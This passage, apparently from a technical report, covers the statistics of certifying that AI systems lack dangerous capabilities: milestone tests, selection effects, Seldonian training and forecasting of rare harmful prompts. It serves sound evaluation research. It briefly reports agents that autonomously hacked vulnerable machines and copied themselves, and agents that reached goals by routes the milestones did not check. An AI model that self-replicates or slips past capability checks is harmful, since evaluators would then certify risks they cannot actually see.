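Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt when it fails. It then needs four successes in B attempts, but they don't have to be consecutive. In the worst case, the success probability is again 8.81% at every milestone. The chance of at least four successes is 0.82% in ten attempts and 1.20% in eleven, so the record supports a campaign of only 10 attempts. Over 169 attempts, an agent with these probabilities would almost certainly complete the task.

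If the agent saves even one checkpoint, after the second milestone, the same calculation supports only 20 attempts. The agent then needs two separate runs of two successes, and there are (B − 2)(B − 3)/2 ways to place them.

The reset rule also determines how much additional testing helps. The table gives the longest campaign that a clean record supports at a completion risk of 1% and 97.5% confidence, using the simple formula for full reset.

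| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Attempts under full reset | Attempts under full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Going from ten to twenty runs per milestone multiplies the full-reset figure by 14 but does not quite double the full-retention figure. The result also depends strongly on the number of milestones, as the last two rows show. An evaluator could get a much stronger certificate by dividing a task into smaller steps, provided the agent still failed at every one, but the gain is genuine only if each step is a separate obstacle.

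### Dividing the runs among milestones

Under either rule, the evaluator should divide the runs equally among the milestones. If all forty runs tested the first milestone and failed, the upper limit on p₁ would be 8.8%. The agent might pass the other three milestones every time, so the limit for the whole task would also be 8.8%. Twenty failures at each of two milestones give a limit of 0.78%, and ten at each of four give 0.006%.

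Checkpoints can change the best division of test runs among milestones. Suppose the agent keeps its progress after the third of four milestones and passes each milestone 1% of the time. The last milestone then takes about 100 attempts, while passing the first three in a row takes about a million. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, an agent that reached the last milestone early would almost certainly pass it, so nearly all the test runs should go to the first three. In a campaign of 200 attempts, the last milestone should get about half as many runs as each of the others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved these shares only in the limit of very small risks, and the best division for a particular campaign can differ somewhat. The evaluator must fix the design before seeing any results.

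### Prepared starting states

The certificate assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was when started from the prepared state, an assumption the forty runs don't test.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with complete runs on ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program. They ran each task 100 times from the start and tested each milestone 100 times, usually starting from the agent's own earlier successes. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell inside the 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks.

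In the tenth, the agent had to modify a program twice. It completed the task 1% of the time, but the milestone estimate was 0.1%, ten times too low. Only seven of 100 runs had passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions that made the second one harder. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, about four times too high.

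Overestimating the risk does not invalidate a safety certificate. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports a case that would lead to an overestimate, in which some agents solved the final statistical stage when they started there but never at the end of the full pipeline. The danger is an underestimate, which can happen when an agent works better from its own files than from those the tester prepared.

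### Routes that the milestones leave out

Højmark and colleagues also graded the complete runs by the final answer alone, which is usually what matters in practice. Under this grading, the milestone method underestimated the success rate, and the measured rate was above the 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
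| Follow clues through folders | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Analyse food sales | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Work out a gift exchange | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Calculate a marathon pace | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| Compute a number sequence | 67% | 75% | 76% |

Chance could explain the last two misses, because a rate measured in 100 runs is uncertain by several percentage points. The first three misses are much too large to be due to chance.

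The agents had found ways around the milestones. On one task, an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess the next answer one time in 12. On another, an agent worked in marathons per hour where the milestone expected kilometres per hour. In a longer account, the same researchers point out that one of DeepMind's own tasks lists installing software after signing up for a service, although either could come first. They consider the method well suited to a task such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent almost has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address in that order.

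Agents can skip milestones in dangerous tasks too. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could break into deliberately vulnerable computers and install a working copy of a model. In one setting, 79% of runs logged in with stolen credentials, but 94% reached the later milestone of full control, because the computer's weakness offered a more direct way in.

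The milestone runs place no limit on the chance that an attempt completes the task by an unlisted route, and this risk can easily exceed the one that the certificate covers. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding this way, a campaign of 169 attempts would succeed about 16% of the time.

Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for milestones that the agent never passed, but it underestimated success even more. An expert reads several possible next actions, ranked by the probability the model gives them, and picks the first that makes progress. Picking the action ranked i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even the top-ranked action halves the estimate, however easy the step. Højmark and colleagues tried this on a task in which the agent only has to keep doubling a number. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, which is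 about what eight halvings give.

### Memory and longer attempts

The certificate holds only if nothing the agent learns during a campaign raises its chance of passing a milestone above the tested value. Practice could easily raise it. An agent that passes each milestone 5% of the time has about a 13% chance of failing all forty tests. If experience then raised its rate to 20%, its chance of passing all four milestones in a row would go from one in 160,000 to one in 625.

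An agent with memory may also keep some of its progress after a failed attempt. For example, it might lose access to a rented computer but keep a working script. An evaluator who can't show that failures erase such gains should use the figure of 10 attempts, not 169.

The length of an attempt also matters. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. For about 8% of the institute's narrower cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Any number of shorter runs could fail on such tasks, and those failures would not put an upper limit on the risk from an agent with a larger budget. A long attempt also lets an agent notice and repair its mistakes, which a series of short, separate attempts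 does not.

### A shared cause

Multiplying the milestone probabilities also requires that no hidden factor makes all the attempts in a campaign succeed or fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with an example that has two milestones and full retention. Before each campaign, chance decides whether all its attempts will succeed, which has probability r, or all will fail. A tester who starts a fresh campaign at either milestone measures a success rate of r, so multiplication gives r² for a campaign of two attempts. The true probability is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. If r is 10%, multiplication gives 1%.

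A cause of this kind would invalidate the certificate from the forty runs. With r at 8.8%, forty fresh runs would all fail 2.5% of the time, so the record can't exclude that value at 97.5% confidence. A campaign of four attempts would succeed 8.8% of the time, about 1,460 times the rate given by multiplying the milestone limits. Bishop and Povyakalo reached the equivalent result for software in 2020, showing that if a system fails only when all its components fail, and the components may fail together in any way, testing them separately gives no stronger bound than testing the whole system. The same limit applies to voting among separately written flight programs.

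For a language-model agent, the shared cause could be an instruction that gets past the model's refusals, or a useful hint from a user. A tester could look for such a cause by running complete tasks and checking whether agents that pass one milestone are unusually likely to pass the next. When every run fails, there are no successes to compare, and patterns among failures are weaker evidence. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage tasks, failed attempts by different agents among the top three ended at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance. But hard stages would produce the same pattern, and the certificate already allows for them.

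### When a capability can be called absent

An evaluator who runs the complete task avoids the assumptions about milestones, but needs many more runs. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the question as a one-sided test of whether the agent's success rate is below a threshold set in advance. The calculation is the same as for failure rates, so concluding that the success rate is below 1%, with a 5% error probability, again requires 299 runs without a success.

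Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Power is the probability that a test supports a conclusion when that conclusion is true. Ten complete runs have no power at a 1% threshold, because even ten failures leave an upper bound of 26% on the agent's success rate. A safe agent could produce ten failures, but an agent that succeeds one time in ten would also produce them 35% of the time.

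They also propose testing sequentially, which lets the evaluator check the results after every run. Their procedure builds on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates, for example 1% and 0.1%. After each run, the evaluator calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at 0.1% than at 1%. A failed run multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a success divides it by ten. The evaluator declares the rate acceptable if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects the agent if it falls to 1/20.

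An agent that never succeeds passes this test after 332 runs. One success adds about 255 runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% needs about 420 runs on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs needs 628 to give it at least a 95% chance of passing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report needing up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is truly absent. They also adjust the test for evaluations that cover several capabilities.

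Sequential testing saves runs by stopping early when the record is good, but no sequential rule can certify a 1% threshold with fewer than the 299 clean runs of the fixed test. The length of the test also depends on the lower rate chosen for comparison. If the evaluator compares 1% with 0.5% instead of 0.1%, certifying an agent that never succeeds takes 595 runs instead of 332. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) criticises an earlier use of the method for driver-assistance systems because the comparison rate was chosen arbitrarily but strongly affected the amount of testing.

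Many runs are also little use if the test would miss the capability in a model that has it. Kaur recommends trying the same procedure on a model already known to have the capability. Suppose a team of expert testers would get a dangerous model to show the capability in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the acceptable model would show it in 85% of campaigns, the factor is only 1.5. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the testers choose each prompt based on the last answer.

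Tests of separate skills and tests of a whole task can also lead to different conclusions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two 2025 studies of self-replication. One tested many component skills and found that the models fell short of what self-replication would require, while the other used fewer but more complete scenarios and found some evidence of the capability.

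A negative finding also goes out of date quickly. Air and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, on their complete break-in and copying task. The model failed in all 85 runs in which it did not refuse, which gives an upper bound of 3.5% on its success rate at 95% confidence. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs.

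## Choosing one system from many tested candidates

Training and tuning produce many versions of a model, and developers usually test several and release the one with the best results. The zero-failure bound doesn't account for this selection, because it applies to a system that the developer chose before seeing the results.

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models that each fail 1% of the time, and runs 300 tests on each. Any one candidate has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of a clean record. If the candidates' results are independent, the chance that at least one of them has a clean record is

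1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 63%

A developer who releases that model and claims 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1% will therefore be wrong 63% of the time instead of 5%. This is a selection effect, the bias that comes from picking a system because its results were good. It distorts the estimate as well as the bound, since the lowest of the 20 observed failure rates averages about 0.13%, an eighth of the true rate.

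Choosing from many candidates raises the chance of a false claim less when the candidates resemble one another. If all 20 models fail on the same inputs and are given the same tests, they pass or fail together, and the chance of a false claim stays at 4.9%. Picking the model with the best record is a sensible way to find a good one when good models are common, but the 95% confidence no longer applies.

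### Inflated scores on leaderboards

Statisticians call this kind of overestimate the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on public rankings of language models. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, had scored 173 models on 500 programming tasks, and two models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models on each draw. They measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. The excess, rescaled to the full test, was 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

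The estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The winners' original scores were off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

An error of 0.9 percentage points makes little difference to a success rate of 79%. In the example of the 20 candidates, however, the true failure rate is only 1%, and the best record understates it by 0.87 points, which is most of the true rate.

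### Three remedies

The developer can require a longer clean record from every candidate. The probability that at least one of 20 bad models passes is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of passing, so limiting each to 0.25% keeps the total at or below 5%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, requires 597 clean trials per candidate, because 0.99^597 is just under 0.25%. The sum is a valid limit even if the candidates' results depend on one another, so the developer can test all 20 on the same 597 prompts.

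| Candidates, each failing 1% of the time | Chance that at least one passes 300 trials | Clean trials each candidate needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 5 | 22% | 459 |
| 20 | 63% | 597 |
| 100 | 99% | 757 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1,673 |

Testing 20 candidates 597 times each takes 11,940 runs, but the developer can drop a candidate at its first failure. A model that fails 1% of the time first fails after about 100 runs on average, so rejecting 20 such models would take about 2,000 runs.

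A remedy that needs fewer tests is to choose a model using the original 300 tests and then run 299 new ones on that model alone. The new tests played no part in the choice, so the ordinary bound applies. This also suits a regulator, who may not know how many candidates the developer discarded. However, the ordinary bound covers only one attempt. If the chosen model fails and the developer gives the runner-up its own 299 tests, the bound must be corrected for two chances of a false pass.

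The third remedy is a bound that covers every member of a finite class of models at once. A model with a failure rate of p or more passes n trials with probability at most (1 − p)^n, which is less than e^(−pn). With N models in the class, the chance that any bad one passes is less than N × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives

n = (ln N + ln 20) / p

For a million models and a limit of 1%, that is (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 1,681 trials, slightly more than the exact figure in the table. The developer may then search the class in any way and choose any model that passed every trial, as long as the class was fixed before anyone saw the test data.

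The number of prompts required grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N, so a million candidates need less than six times as many prompts as one. Running every candidate on every prompt could still take 1.7 billion runs, so the bound is most useful when candidates take little compute to score, such as different cut-offs applied to stored answers. The bound can't practically cover every network that training might produce, because a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the formula then requires about 1.1 trillion clean trials.

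### Repairing a model and testing it again

Selection can also happen with a single model. Suppose it fails three of 300 tests, and the developer repairs it and reruns the same tests. If each repair only changes which inputs fail and leaves the failure rate at 1%, 20 successive versions have the same 63% chance of producing a clean record as 20 separate candidates. Real repairs can be worse, because they target the failures the developer saw. A patch that blocks only those three prompts produces a clean record immediately but barely changes the failure rate.

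*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the bias from repeated testing. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions, which were not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the runs where Hu and Tang checked every rewrite on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

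Testing each rewrite for statistical significance before accepting it doesn't restore the guarantee, because the test assumes one fixed candidate and fresh questions. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on questions the loop never used. With 64 such questions, the reported gain was right on average, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points.

Choosing by old test results can also select a version that is no longer safe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language models edit programs that check whether a user has permission to act. Some edited versions saved time by storing earlier permission decisions, which was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that permission could lapse without the program detecting it. In 22 of 48 experiments, software that chose among stored versions by their old scores kept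 an unsafe one, although a correct version was available each time. When the software rescored the versions under the new rules, all 48 choices passed the updated tests, but separate tests not used to choose them found three unsafe.

### What a reused test set can support

The finite-class bound helps explain when reusing tests is safe. A developer who can't see the tests can adapt to them only through what the tester reports. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if the reports so far fit into k bits, the risk of a false result grows by a factor of at most 2^k. This is because there are only 2^k possible sets of reports, and each leads to one choice of what to test next.

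Suppose a tester keeps 597 prompts secret, tells the developer only whether each version passed or failed, and stops at the first pass. The developer can then reach the 20th version only after 19 reports of failure. The developer's method can therefore produce only 20 different versions, and the tester can use the same 597 prompts for all of them. If the tester also reports the number of failures each time, there are vastly more possible histories, and by the same argument the tester needs about 19,000 prompts. Using new prompts for each version would then take fewer, 20 × 597, or 11,940. Telling the developer which prompts failed reveals even more.

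Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many averages a tester can estimate from one dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the tester fixes all m questions in advance, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of m. If the questions depend on earlier answers and each gets fresh data, the amount grows in proportion to m. Dwork and colleagues proved that adding suitable random noise to every answer reduces this growth to roughly the square root of m. The proof uses differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence the answers, so an analyst learns too little about individual records to tailor a model to them. A second procedure can answer exponentially many questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data.

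The 2015 paper turned this into a practical method called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through a program. For each question, the program compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

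Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem using random data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same held-out set. When the analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%.

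The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem requires more than 100 million held-out records to answer 20 questions to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. A developer with 20 versions of a model would need far less data to run fresh tests. The work is more useful for explaining why a tester should reveal as little as possible. The same bias arises when an analyst tries several statistical models and keeps the one with the most reassuring forecast.

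### Training with a built-in safety test

A training method can include the fresh test as its last step. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a measure g of bad behaviour, scaled so that zero or less is acceptable, and a tolerated error probability δ. The algorithm must satisfy

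P(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm usually splits its data in two and uses the first part to find a model that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that one model. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe because no model is deployed.

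The researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' own summary, reports that standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the required 0.05 points and always returned a model. In a second experiment, the Seldonian algorithm predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithm reliably met all five, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one.

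In the third experiment, the algorithms chose rules for adjusting a simulated diabetic patient's insulin doses. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose a rule that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, although it too had a penalty for low blood sugar.

Some of these algorithms use Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call such versions "quasi-Seldonian" because the assumption is reasonable but not strictly true. The assumption would be dangerous for rare failures scored as pass or fail, because the t-test puts the upper bound on the failure rate at zero whenever no failures are observed.

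In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the design to language models. They trained one model to score answers for helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score them for harm. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, with a margin to improve its chance of passing the final safety test. In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, the method never returned an unsafe model, which puts an upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate, just under the 10% it allows. Every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials don't show how reliably the test rejects an unsafe one.

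The certificate covers the average score that the cost model gives. Many very harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones in an average, and the cost model may score some answers incorrectly. Training also rewards the language model for answers that the cost model scores as harmless, even when that score is wrong, and a safety test that uses the same cost model repeats the error.

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a common proof for a broad family of such methods and sets out the statistical assumptions they share. It also points out that learned evaluators and inferred feedback can make the test data depend on one another or on the model under test, in which case the calculation may certify a system that violates its safety limit. This could happen, for example, if the developer trained the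 evaluator on the prompts in the safety test. The paper derives conditions under which a valid certificate is still possible.

### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

Developers often keep one trained model and choose only a setting, such as how confident it must be before it answers. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each setting as a hypothesis that the error rate is too high. The method tests all the hypotheses on data that the model did not train on, correcting for the number of tests. The user may then choose any setting whose hypothesis is rejected, even by comparing the settings' performance on the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them together. If no hypothesis is rejected, the method returns no setting.

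The Bonferroni correction works here but is stricter than necessary when there are many similar settings. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The user lists the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, and tests each in turn at the full 5% level, stopping at the first that fails. A false pass can happen only if the first bad setting on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

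If the developer in the example put the 20 candidates in order beforehand, each would need only 299 clean trials. Since all 20 are bad, the first would fail and end the procedure 95% of the time. But a bad candidate at the top of the list would also block any good ones below it. Unlike confidence thresholds, separately trained models have no natural order, so the developer would need other data to rank them.

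Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on image labelling, medical spending and other tasks. In one experiment, a classifier had to recognise unfamiliar images and also give reliable sets of labels for familiar ones. The researchers tested about a million combinations of two thresholds on 8,000 images. They used a more flexible procedure. When a combination passes, the procedure transfers its share of the permitted error to neighbouring combinations. With a permitted error of 10%, it chose a combination that broke the limits in 10% of repetitions, so it was almost no stricter than necessary. In other experiments, bounds that had to hold for every threshold at once performed poorly.

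Later papers apply these ideas to language models and medical decisions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a fixed sequence to decide which answers a language model may give. *StepCOPS* (2026) compares differently trained language models, using one part of the data to propose a minimum score for each and another part to test it. It applies Holm's correction, under which the strongest of 20 results must pass at a twentieth of the permitted error, the next at a nineteenth, and so on. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) divides the permitted error among all candidate clinical decision rules and all patient groups. Its list of candidates must be final before anyone sees the safety results, and adding more after some have failed "would require a new validity argument".

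### The cost of holding data back

Data that a developer reserves for a safety test can't improve the model, and the test may reject a model that is good enough. Losing the training data often does little harm. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 examples and trained on 72,000. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it rated their model more helpful than one trained without the safety test in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. In the grade experiments, Thomas and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy. Reserving data does much more harm when the limit is so low that the safety test needs millions of trials.

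Rejection is a more serious problem. A model only twice as good as required usually fails a 299-trial test, so a developer with little data will often get no solution. This matters more when there is no existing system to fall back on. The insulin algorithm kept the existing dosing rule until it had enough evidence for a better one, which took one to five months of simulated data. A company can likewise keep its previous model in service if it has one.

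Sending several candidates to the safety test can reduce rejections. In an example from *CSPI-MT* (2024), a single candidate rule fails, but at least one passes when several are tested with a correction for their number. Suppose three models each have a failure rate of 0.1%. Each has a 74% chance of passing all 299 trials of a test designed for one candidate. Correcting for three candidates lengthens the test to 408 trials, and the chance that at least one model passes is then 96% if they fail independently. This takes up to 1,224 runs. Testing only one of the models 628 times and allowing up to two failures gives it a 97% chance of passing, so submitting several is worthwhile mainly when the developer is unsure which model is good.

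Other methods avoid splitting the data or refusing to return a model. *SNPL* (2025) learns and evaluates decision rules on the same data, using bounds that hold for all the remaining rules at once. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses a model that would be unsafe on its own, but rejects some of its outputs. Its guarantee limits the average loss over many uses of the method, whereas a Seldonian algorithm guarantees with high probability that the particular model it returns meets the limit.

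A developer whose model is refused will probably retrain it and try again. If the second attempt uses the same safety data, the developer is again selecting on those data. Even with fresh data, each attempt carries a chance of up to 5% of a false pass. After 20 attempts with bad models, the chance that at least one has passed is back to about 63%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer has to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the 5% among them.

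## Forecasting the worst prompts in deployment from a small sample

A popular chatbot receives far more prompts than its developer can test, so its most dangerous prompts will probably be ones that nobody tried before release. If a chatbot passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but that could still mean up to 300 failures in every 100,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate how dangerous the worst of the untested prompts will be.

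The method, developed mostly at Anthropic, starts from each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the behaviour being tested for. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a harmful one. Jones and colleagues use these differences, which a pass-or-fail record leaves out, to extrapolate.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

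The aim is to find the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the number of prompts in deployment. When n is much larger than the test set, the tester has to extrapolate. Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate directly because they can differ by many powers of ten and can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

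ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 1,000 has −1.93, and 50% has 0.37. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 1, so every point on an extrapolated line converts back into a valid probability.

The tester sorts the m test prompts by score and estimates that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts would score above the i-th highest. The next step is to fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

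log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast score, which converts back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and so p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the share of draws above a high score falls exponentially, which makes log S a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with the training of language models, where a similar double logarithm of probability improves steadily with computation. They argue that searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason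 to try the line but doesn't prove that it fits.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. According to the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 1,000. The score rises by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, as the prompts become ten times rarer, so each further tenfold step halves −log p, which is the same as taking the square root of p.

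| Share of prompts above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.24 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.55 | 18% |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would have seen no harmful answers about 98.5% of the time. Over 100,000 uses, however, the same line implies about 1.5 harmful answers on average and a 77% chance of at least one. Most of this risk comes from the many prompts that fail less often than the worst one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability.

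### Checking the forecasts

The researchers wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers then calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would give one particular harmful answer to every prompt. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could compare each forecast with the actual worst prompt in the deployment set.

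The comparison method is a log-normal model, which assumes the scores follow a bell curve. It estimates the curve's average and spread from all the test prompts, not just the top ten.

| | Straight line | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst prompt, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the worst prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of prompts above a danger threshold, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
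| Average error for the chance of any harmful answer, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these misses are harmless because the probabilities were tiny. The average absolute error was below two percentage points.

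*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives a more favourable figure, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. But 100,000 prompts can supply only one separate deployment set of 90,000, so each combination of question and model contributes a single forecast at that size.

As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the log-normal model's average error for the share of prompts above a threshold rose from 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten, while the error of the straight line fell slightly. The rise is partly explained by the larger sets being used to forecast rarer behaviour. More data also make the estimate of a bell curve's centre more precise, but do not correct the curve's shape far from the centre.

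Measuring harm by one fixed sentence is narrow, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. When the worst test prompt was below 50% and the worst deployment prompt was above it, three-quarters of the forecasts were also above 50%. This version needs many more answers, though importance sampling might reduce the number.

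The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the model's instructions instead of the question. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. When the researchers combined the results of ten questions into one measure, however, the log-normal model had a slightly smaller error, 6 points against 7.

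### Other tails through the same points

With the same test prompts, a developer using the log-normal model would have underestimated the worst prompt more than twice as often as one using the straight line. The worked example in the following table shows how much this choice can matter. All four tails agree with the two levels from the test, one in a million and one in 1,000.

| Growth of the score beyond the test | Level that 1 prompt in 10,000 exceeds | Level that 1 in 100,000 exceeds |
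|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold step adds half as much as the last | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Bell curve | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| Straight line | 3.2% | 18% |
| Each tenfold step adds twice as much as the last | 18% | 90% |

Depending on the shape of the distribution's tail, the worst of 100,000 prompts is either a minor problem or produces a harmful answer almost every time. Extreme value theory is consistent with both outcomes.

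Ten scores are hardly enough to tell whether the steps stay equal, halve or double. Statisticians describe this pattern with a shape parameter, which is zero for equal steps (the straight line), about −0.3 when the steps halve and about 0.3 when they double. The usual estimate of this parameter from ten scores has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so halving and doubling are each only about one standard error from the straight line.

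Even a tester who knew that the tail was straight would have trouble estimating its slope. Ten scores have nine gaps between them, so the best estimate has a standard error of one third of the slope. If the score in the example rose a third more slowly or more quickly with rarity, the forecast of 18% would become 4% or 39%. That range includes the 9% forecast from the bell curve.

Using the 50 highest of 1,000 scores reduces the standard error to a seventh, but the lowest of those scores is fairly common, since about one prompt in 20 scores at least that high. If the tail bends, a line fitted that far down won't match the extreme scores it is meant to forecast.

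The ten highest scores always cover a single tenfold range of rarity, from rank ten to rank one, so a larger test set moves them further into the tail without spreading them out. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 extends this range by two more tenfold steps, and a forecast to a billion extends it by six. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach billions of prompts because the extra distance on a logarithmic plot is small, but they checked it only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. Reliability growth curves for flight software have the same weakness.

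### Noise and curvature

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of the straight-line forecast come from. For the highest score in deployment,

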